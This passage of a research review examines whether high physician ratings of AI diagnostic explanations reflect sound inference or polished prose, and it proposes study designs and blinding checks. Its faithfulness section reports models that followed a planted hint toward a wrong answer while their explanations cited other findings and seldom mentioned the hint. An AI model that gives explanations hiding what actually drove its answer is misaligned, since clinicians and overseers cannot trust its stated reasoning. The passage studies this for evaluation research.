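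A perfect R-IDEA score doesn't show that a differential is safe, because the scale requires one well-explained alternative and doesn't specify which. For a patient with chest pain, a writer could explain a pulled muscle and acid reflux perfectly without mentioning a heart attack. The physicians weren't detectably better at including such dangerous diagnoses, so the model's omissions aren't evidence that it reasons worse than they do.

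### Correct answers with flawed reasons

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for faulty reasoning behind correct answers. The study gave GPT-4V 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with at least one medical image, and asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians working from memory and 95.2% for physicians who could look things up.

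Nine physicians then marked each part of GPT-4V's explanations as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They found flaws in 35.5% of the explanations for correct answers, or about 60 of 169. Of the 169, 27.2% had flaws in the image description, 12.4% in the reasoning and 8.9% in the medical knowledge. In one, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease.

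Most of these flaws would not arise in a written case, where someone has already described the scan. Between 12% and 21% of the correct answers had a flaw in knowledge or reasoning, depending on how often the two occurred together. The 35.5% figure also counts small omissions and serious mistakes alike. Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' own reasons, so physicians who answered correctly might have had flawed reasons just as often.

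Later studies have found similar problems by other methods, again mostly with images:

- *DrVD-Bench* (2025) found that many models named a diagnosis correctly more often than they recognised the lesion that supported it.
- *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes models that chose the right answer without access to the image, and others that cited features the image did not contain.
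- In *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), misread images still caused most failures in reasoning.

In *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (2026), coherence was a poor guide to whether an explanation was useful or matched the reasoning in the published case. Explanations by o4-mini and a Claude model scored 4.54 and 4.29 for coherence, but only 2.29 and 2.12 for usefulness. Their match with the published reasoning was also poor, at 0.28 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). A low match doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad, since there can be more than one sound argument for a diagnosis.

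A model can also do well at the end of a text-only case and badly at the start. Jiang and colleagues summarise a 2026 study in which Rao and colleagues took 21 models through 29 standard cases. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the early differential, where they tended to settle on one diagnosis too soon. *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the models failed to produce an accurate initial differential in more than 80% of attempts. Such a high figure probably depends on a strict definition of failure. Physicians also do worse when they have less information.

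Jiang and colleagues also describe a test by Ismail and colleagues that weighted checklist items by clinical importance. Across five deliberately difficult scenarios, models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes items but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. An unweighted total would largely hide this difference. But the critical items may just be harder, and physicians might show the same pattern.

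### Leads that survive without prose

Models have often kept their advantage when graders judged only their lists of diagnoses, as o1 did in the emergency department experiment and o1-preview did on 101 published cases. NEJM Clinician reports that Google's medical model AMIE listed the correct diagnosis more often than unassisted physicians across more than 300 published cases. The physicians had the patients' test results, while AMIE had only the history.

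A model might do well on published cases because it saw them in training. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's performance on cases from before and after its training cutoff. The model's differential included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. The drop was not significant, but the overall figures imply only about 34 later cases, too few to rule out a drop of 20 percentage points. Memorization is a much less plausible explanation for the emergency department result, because those cases came from unpublished hospital records.

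The same study also compared o1-preview's probability estimates with GPT-4's and with those of 553 clinicians from an earlier survey. In five primary care cases, each estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. o1-preview's estimates were similar to GPT-4's and varied far less than the clinicians'. It did substantially better than both in one case, when estimating the probability of cardiac ischaemia (poor blood flow to the heart) after a test. The model therefore also did well on a measure that doesn't depend on prose, but its improvement over GPT-4 was modest.

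Script concordance tests give less favourable results. Test-takers rate how much a new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. For the woman with the swollen calf, they might rate how much a normal scan of the lung arteries should lower the suspicion of embolism. Their score depends on how closely their answers match those of an expert panel. Jiang and colleagues report that McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten models, which scored substantially lower than on multiple-choice exams. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and rarely answered that a finding made no difference. A model that answers this way could name the right diagnosis and still overstate how strongly each finding supports it.

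Diagnostic accuracy measured without the model's prose is good evidence against the view that high reasoning scores reflect only good writing. But the model could have reached the right diagnosis by matching the case to a familiar pattern without weighing the findings correctly, as some of GPT-4V's answers suggest.

### How 37 physicians ranked whole case analyses

In *Do I Trust the AI?*, presented at the CHI conference, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what physicians value when they judge an entire case analysis. Senior physicians wrote nine cases in five specialties. Six language models and three physicians (a senior specialist, a junior specialist and one from another field) analysed each case. Each analyst questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, and then gave a diagnosis with reasons and a treatment plan. The researchers edited the responses into a uniform style.

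Another 37 physicians reviewed the cases in sets of three. They ranked the nine analyses of each case from best to worst and scored each analysis from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, which the researchers had identified in interviews with 11 other physicians. They could see reference answers on the screen as they worked.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 ranked highest overall, with the senior specialists just behind. The junior specialists ranked in the middle, and the non-specialists ranked below nearly all the models. Because the style was uniform, surface features probably affected the ranking less than in most comparisons, although analyses that covered more could still have had an advantage. Only eight physicians wrote analyses, and none was older than 33, so the human competition was also limited.

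Xu and colleagues then estimated how much each of the seven scores contributed to an analysis's rank. The last column shows their coefficients as the change in the odds of a better rank for each extra point on a score, assuming the scores were not rescaled before entering the model.

| Quality scored | Coefficient | Odds of a better rank per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived clinical acceptability | 0.58 | × 1.79 |
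| Logic of the questions asked | 0.44 | × 1.55 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 0.36 | × 1.43 |
| Soundness of reasoning | 0.33 | × 1.39 |
| Completeness of treatment | 0.26 | × 1.30 |
| Completeness of diagnosis | 0.23 | × 1.26 |
| Appropriateness of treatment | 0.18 | × 1.20 |

Perceived clinical acceptability predicted the physicians' overall rankings more strongly than diagnostic accuracy did. Acceptability was an overall judgement of whether they could act on the analysis in practice, and its definition included coherent reasoning, feasible actions and awareness of risk. An overall score like this will naturally predict an overall ranking well. It also captures some of the effect of accuracy, because a wrong diagnosis makes an analysis less acceptable. The result therefore doesn't show that the physicians cared more about the impression an analysis made than about whether it was right. The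 difference between the two coefficients (0.22) is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.11 if the estimates are independent and more if they are negatively correlated, as estimates for overlapping qualities usually are.

In 86% of comparisons, the scores correctly predicted which of two analyses a physician ranked higher, so the physicians' rankings mostly followed their own judgements of quality. The MOOVE clinicians also seldom chose the answer they had scored lower. In both studies, though, presentation could have raised a text's scores as well as clinicians' preference for it.

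An outside measure of accuracy is a better check. Xu and colleagues combined the seven scores into a "perceived capability" score for each model and compared it with how often the model's first diagnosis was exactly right on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark of real cases. Models with higher accuracy generally had higher perceived capability, as the reasoning account predicts.

Perceived capability rose more slowly at the top of the benchmark. Physicians may have trouble telling very good models apart, but there are simpler explanations. Perceived capability scores can't go above 5, so they have less room to rise as models improve. The benchmark also doesn't measure how a model questions patients and plans treatment, both of which affected the physicians' rankings. Finally, Xu and colleagues report that the curve explains 97% of the variation, but it is fitted to six models, and a flexible curve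 can come close to six points even if the bend isn't real.

The evidence best fits the view that high reasoning scores partly reflect diagnostic accuracy and partly reflect good documentation. Models have an advantage in finding the right diagnosis on many written cases, and physicians' judgements partly track it. But the R-IDEA results show that models can do better on documentation without being more accurate. No study has measured both on the same explanations in a way that would show how much each contributes to a model's score.

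### Raters who know the answer

Raters who know the true diagnosis may give too much credit to reasoning that reached it. Suppose two physicians read the same explanation, which puts pneumonia first because of a woman's sharp pain and low oxygen, even though the evidence at the time favoured embolism. One physician learns that a scan later showed an embolism, and the other learns that the woman had pneumonia. The second physician may well score the reasoning higher.

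If raters give higher reasoning scores when the diagnosis is correct, they will exaggerate the reasoning lead of whichever side is right more often. For example, if a correct diagnosis adds one point to the reasoning score, and a model is right 80% of the time while physicians are right 60% of the time, the model gains an average of 0.2 points over the physicians, even if its reasoning is no better.

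The physicians in the CHI study could see the reference answers, and their scores for diagnostic accuracy and soundness of reasoning correlated at 0.76. Seeing the answers could have raised that correlation, but sound reasoning also leads to correct diagnoses more often, so we would expect a high correlation from careful raters too. Researchers could separate these effects by showing physicians the same explanation with different final diagnoses. No published study appears to have done this with AI explanations.

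Raters can still recognise weak reasoning behind a correct diagnosis. In one rare neurological case, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a diagnosis that most of the other analysts missed, but Xu and colleagues report that its reasoning was incoherent and didn't support the conclusion. One physician also criticised a model for suggesting tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. Jin and colleagues' raters also had the official answers and explanations, but still found flaws in more than a third of the explanations for correct answers. The true rate of flawed explanations would be higher if knowing the answers made the raters lenient.

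Raters who aren't given the correct answer may overlook mistakes, because a physician who doesn't know what a scan shows is unlikely to notice that a model has misread it. Jin and colleagues assigned one physician to each of nine specialties. The physicians who had answered more of the questions correctly themselves also tended to find flaws in a larger share of GPT-4V's explanations (a rank correlation of 0.92). The questions differed between specialties, so this could partly reflect which specialties GPT-4V did worst in.

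### Explanations that don't describe how the model decided

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer. No rater, however expert or well blinded, can judge this from the text alone, because different processes could produce the same words. Physicians' notes can have the same problem, since an experienced physician may suspect an embolism at once and work out the reasons while writing the note.

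GPT-4 showed early signs of this. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, published in 2024, found that the model was about as accurate when told to reason like a physician as when given ordinary step-by-step instructions, possibly because it reached its answer the same way each time and then wrote it up in the requested format.

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the question and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to quote the part of the question that supported each step of their reasoning. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

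This doesn't necessarily mean that the models ignored the other 90% of their stated reasons, because a finding can support a diagnosis without being necessary for it. If the description of the woman with the swollen calf left out the swelling, her recent surgery and low oxygen would still point to embolism. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time underestimates how much the steps matter together.

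They also conclude that removing a step improved answers more often than it harmed them, but accuracy fell slightly for all three models. The discrepancy arises because they compared rates for groups of very different sizes. GPT-5 initially had 92 correct answers and only eight wrong ones, so a low rate of harm among the correct answers outweighed a high rate of improvement among the wrong ones.

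*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test on six mostly smaller models. Removing a clinical concept that a model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

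Rewording the questions without removing anything also changed the answers, about 22% of the time on average across the six models. Removing a cited concept had little more effect, so many of the changes may reflect unstable answers. Instability could also explain the difference between correct and incorrect answers, because a model that is guessing is more likely to change its answer for any reason. The results still give little evidence that the cited concepts drove the answers, but they don't show that correct answers have less faithful explanations.

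*Walk the Talk?* (2025) looked for factors that influenced models' answers but were missing from their explanations. One model's answer to a medical question depended heavily on the patient's mental status on arrival, but its explanations seldom mentioned it. Explanations by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less faithful overall than those by the older GPT-3.5, although the estimate for GPT-3.5 was very uncertain. Better models therefore may not write more faithful explanations.

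The clearest evidence comes from another test by Afolabi and colleagues, who added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini almost never did. The automatic search for these mentions may have missed subtle ones, but probably not nearly all of them. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model may follow such hints less often when it writes a full differential.

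The same thing could happen with a diagnostic explanation. Suppose the notes on the woman with the swollen calf included a colleague's remark that she "obviously has pneumonia". A model might put pneumonia first because of the remark but justify this by citing her sharp pain and low oxygen. A physician who read only the explanation could judge how well those findings support pneumonia, but could not tell that the model would have put embolism first without the remark.

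## How can a study separate the quality of the prose from the quality of the inference?

Researchers can vary the prose and the inference independently and measure how much each changes physicians' scores. Reducing every response to a list of diagnoses is simpler, but it discards the reasoning that raters were supposed to judge. Style control and length penalties are also simpler and keep the reasoning, but they can treat useful sentences as padding.

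### Four versions of one explanation

The most direct design starts with one sound and one flawed argument about the same patient. Researchers write each argument in plain and in polished prose of the same length. For the woman with the swollen calf, the four versions might be:

| | Plain prose | Polished prose |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Most likely is pulmonary embolism. She had surgery recently. Her calf is swollen. These suggest a clot. Pneumonia is less likely because the chest X-ray is clear. Also, she has no fever. | The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary embolism: her recent surgery and swollen calf both point to a clot. Pneumonia is less likely, given her clear chest X-ray and the absence of fever. |
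| Flawed argument | Most likely is pneumonia. She has sharp pain. Her oxygen is low. These suggest an infection. Pulmonary embolism is less likely because the blood pressure is normal. Also, her pulse is 92. | The most likely diagnosis is pneumonia: her sharp pain and low oxygen both point to an infection. Pulmonary embolism is less likely, given her normal blood pressure and the pulse of 92. |

Each version has 32 words, ranks the same two diagnoses and cites four true findings, so a rater who only counted findings would score them all equally. The flawed argument leaves out the surgery and the swollen calf, and cites pain and low oxygen, which fit a clot just as well as an infection.

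A physician who read two versions of the same case would soon notice what had changed. Researchers can avoid this by using many cases and giving each physician one randomly chosen version of each case. The panel as a whole then scores all four versions.

Suppose physicians rated the soundness of the reasoning from 1 to 10 and produced these averages, which are invented:

| | Plain | Polished | Gain from polish |
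|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| Flawed | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.8 |

Three calculations summarise the result:

> effect of inference = (7.0 + 7.6) / 2 − (4.0 + 5.8) / 2 = 2.4
>
> effect of prose = (7.6 + 5.8) / 2 − (7.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 1.2
>
> interaction = 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2

These raters respond more to the inference than to the prose, but the interaction between the two is the most worrying result. They deduct 3.0 points for the flawed argument when the prose is plain and only 1.8 when it is polished, so good writing makes them more lenient towards bad reasoning. If the interaction were zero, they would deduct the same amount for the flaw in either style.

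A negative interaction can also arise when sound explanations score near the maximum and have little room to gain. The interaction is harder to measure than the other two effects. With the same number of independent scores, its standard error is twice as large, so researchers need four times as many scores to measure it with the same precision.

### Rewriting without changing the claims

No published study appears to have asked physicians to score all four versions of a diagnostic explanation. The closest examples of controlled rewriting come from research on AI judges. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers produced pairs of scientific papers that differed in linguistic style, under rules that kept the content, length and structure the same. They checked the content and style before giving the papers to AI reviewers.

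Checking that restyled explanations keep their meaning matters because rewriting can alter it. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), human evaluators compared 320 research ideas with restyled versions and judged that 93.1% of the versions kept the scientific substance, which leaves about 22 that did not. If each change of substance lowered a score by 3 points, changes in 6.9% of the versions would lower the average by about 0.2 points. That hardly matters for a prose effect of 1.2 points, but it could account for most of an effect of 0.3 points.

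Medical text may be harder to rewrite accurately. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite expert answers for lay readers, with instructions to keep the meaning identical and add nothing. For answers from an online consultation service, medical experts gave the physicians' originals an average accuracy score of 5.00 out of 5 and all four sets of rewrites 3.00.

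This drop is weak evidence that the rewrites were wrong. The standard deviation was 2.83, which is what one rating of 1 and one of 5 would give, so the averages probably come from two experts who disagreed completely. The same table also has an average of 4.00 with a standard deviation of 2.83, which two ratings on a five-point scale can't produce.

An automatic comparison of meaning gave these rewrites average similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.93 out of 1, but Barone and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss a wrong dose or an omitted clinical detail. As a better check, physicians who are not raters could list the claims in each version without seeing the other versions, and researchers could discard any pair whose lists differ.

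Other researchers have edited AI answers to match physicians' style. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, Cicek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 12 emergency heart-procedure scenarios from seven models and five early-career cardiologists. Another cardiologist removed formatting, disclaimers and conversational filler from the AI answers without correcting the clinical content. Thirty experienced cardiologists then scored the answers, believing that all twelve writers were trainees.

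ChatGPT averaged 87.4 points out of 120 and the physicians 80.7. The weakest model scored only 59.0 after the same editing, so the raters were responding to more than formatting. But the study had no unedited versions for comparison, so it can't show how much the original style would have changed the scores. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that the editing may have changed tone or emphasis. They also told the models to reason step by step but didn't give the physicians that guidance.

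Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, made lighter changes to AI answers. They took human answers to 25 cancer questions, asked three models for answers of similar length, and removed phrases such as "As an AI chatbot" from the models' text. Three oncologists gave GPT-4-Turbo an average of 4.13 out of 5 and the human answers 3.20. The human writers were social workers, though, so the gap could easily reflect a difference in medical knowledge.

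Heavier editing can change the content being rated as well as the prose. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited pairs of hospital-stay summaries, one by a physician and one by a model, to meet the same quality standard. Attending physicians rated the physicians' and model's edited summaries equal overall, but found slightly more confabulations (invented details) in the model's. The residents had changed much more than style, so the equal ratings are weak evidence about the quality of the original summaries.

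In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, explanations that physicians had revised from AI drafts scored higher than those written by physicians alone or AI alone. Raters saw only the final texts, so the ratings don't separate the contribution of the draft from that of the revision.

Asking a model for a new text from the same source material isn't a substitute for rewriting an existing text. Hack and colleagues gave the models each urology paper without its abstract, so the models chose which findings to report as well as how to word them. The researchers also set a 250-word limit, but 35 of the 45 AI abstracts exceeded it, so a study that depends on matched length has to measure the length of the finished texts.

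### Planting a known error

Researchers can also insert a mistake into a sound explanation and measure how far its score falls. The kind of mistake determines what the test can show:

| Planted error | Example | What a rater must do to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | "Her chest X-ray shows an infection." | Compare the text with the case |
| Faulty inference | "Her clear chest X-ray makes pneumonia more likely." | Judge what the finding implies |
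| Omission | No mention of her recent surgery | Notice what is missing |

The faulty inference is especially useful if embolism stays at the top of the list, because the diagnosis is still right and a lower score must be due to the reasoning.

If the score doesn't fall, the raters may have missed the error, or the rubric may have given them no way to penalise it. R-IDEA, for example, read literally, awards points for citing objective findings but deducts none for misinterpreting them. Asking raters to mark any errors after they finish scoring would distinguish these two explanations.

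Trials of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice too readily, show how to build the materials. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the other half would receive recommendations for the same cases without deliberate errors, and everyone would see the cases in random order.

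Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 14.0 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning after adjustment (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). If this figure averages all six cases and the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

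These scores measure the physicians' own diagnoses and reasons, not their ratings of the recommendations. The same materials would suit a rating study in which one group would rate each recommendation with the error included and another would rate it with the error removed.

The order of the texts also matters. To build trust, the experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* first showed 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions about mammograms, supposedly from an AI, and then a set of 40 that included 12 wrong ones. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In a rating study, a similar run of good explanations could make raters less watchful, so researchers should randomise the order unless they want to study trust.

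Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which is their main drawback. A researcher's false sentence can clash with the rest of the explanation, while a model's own mistake often fits the argument around it. The size of the drop in ratings also depends on how serious the error is. A separate group of physicians could rate the seriousness of each error from a bare list of claims, and researchers could use those scores to judge whether a two-point drop is too small.

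### Checking the blinding

Polished prose could also change scores by making raters suspect that an AI wrote the text. To check this, researchers can ask raters to guess the author and say how confident they are. *Drug-Free Noninvasive Thermal Nerve Block*, a study of a sham medical device, covered both in one question with five options, ranging from a strong belief that the treatment was a sham to a strong belief that it was real. Researchers should ask after all scoring is complete, because the question can make raters look for signs of AI.

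Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, report that 29% of patients chose "don't know" at one site of a trial and 72% at another. They attribute the gap to how staff and patients interacted, and recommend dropping the option so that everyone has to guess. A confidence rating would still let raters show they were guessing at random.

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare ways to summarise the answers. Researchers calculate the Bang index separately for AI texts and human texts:

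> Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

It is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if every guess is wrong. The James index gives one figure for the whole study. Its full formula is longer, but if raters make equally many definite guesses about AI and human texts, it reduces to:

> James index = 1 − correct guesses / all answers

The test of Dr. CaBot, an AI system that wrote case discussions, is a small example. When physicians guessed who wrote the 31 AI texts, they were right 8 times, wrong 22 times and "unsure" once. The Bang index is (8 − 22) / 31, or −0.45. The counts for the human texts are the same, so the James index is 1 − 16/62, or 0.74. The table adds two other studies, including one in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer had made an initial reading.

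| Texts | Bang, AI | Bang, human | James | Definite guesses that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaBot and expert discussions | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.74 | 27% |
| Claude and human urology abstracts | −0.19 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 51% |
| AI and sonographer readings | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 57% |

The Bang indices correctly show that CaBot has the worst result in the table, because raters systematically mistook AI text for human text and human text for AI text. The usual rule that a James index above 0.5 means successful blinding would instead rank it best. The two Bang indices for the urology abstracts have opposite signs because urologists called about 60% of each kind human, so their beliefs were almost unrelated to the true source.

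Both indices can suggest that blinding succeeded when most answers are "don't know", even if the definite guesses are usually correct. For the first grader in the emergency department experiment, who seldom guessed, the James index would be about 0.85 and the average Bang index 0.14, yet 93% of the definite guesses were correct. Petroff and colleagues use a nearly identical invented example to criticise the James index. Researchers should therefore report the number and accuracy of definite guesses separately.

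In the four-version experiment, researchers can also compare how often raters suspect that AI wrote the plain and polished versions. If raters suspect this equally often for both, beliefs about authorship are unlikely to explain the effect of prose.

### Treating raters and cases as samples

A different panel of physicians might care more about polish, and flaws might be easier to spot in a different set of cases, so a study's margin of error should account for variation in both raters and cases. Hack and colleagues used a statistical model that gave each reviewer and each abstract its own baseline. A study of prose should also let the effect of polish vary between raters, because two equally strict physicians may differ in how much they value good writing.

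Cicek and colleagues accounted for differences between their 30 raters, but they analysed each writer's total score across 12 scenarios, all about the same imaginary 55-year-old with a heart attack. The 95% interval for ChatGPT's lead over the physicians, 0.00 to 13.37 points, therefore doesn't show how much the lead might change with other patients.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average score from k raters, where r is the reliability of a single rater:

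> reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Reliability of one rater | Two raters | Six raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The first row uses the estimate for a single rheumatologist judging the accuracy of Gemini's answers, and the other two rows use invented values. Going from two raters to six raises reliability most, in absolute terms, when individual raters are moderately unreliable. When they are very unreliable, even six are not enough. Adding raters can't remove a preference for polished prose that they all share, but the four-version experiment measures that preference as the effect of prose.

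Extra cases can't make up for having too few raters. Suppose the effect of polish varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and between cases with a standard deviation of 1.0. Leaving out the random noise in individual scores, the standard error of the average effect is:

> standard error = √(0.6² / number of raters + 1.0² / number of cases)

For the same total of 120 scores, the standard error is 0.44 if two raters score 60 cases each and 0.33 if six raters score 20 cases each. With two raters, the standard error could not fall below 0.42, however many cases they scored.
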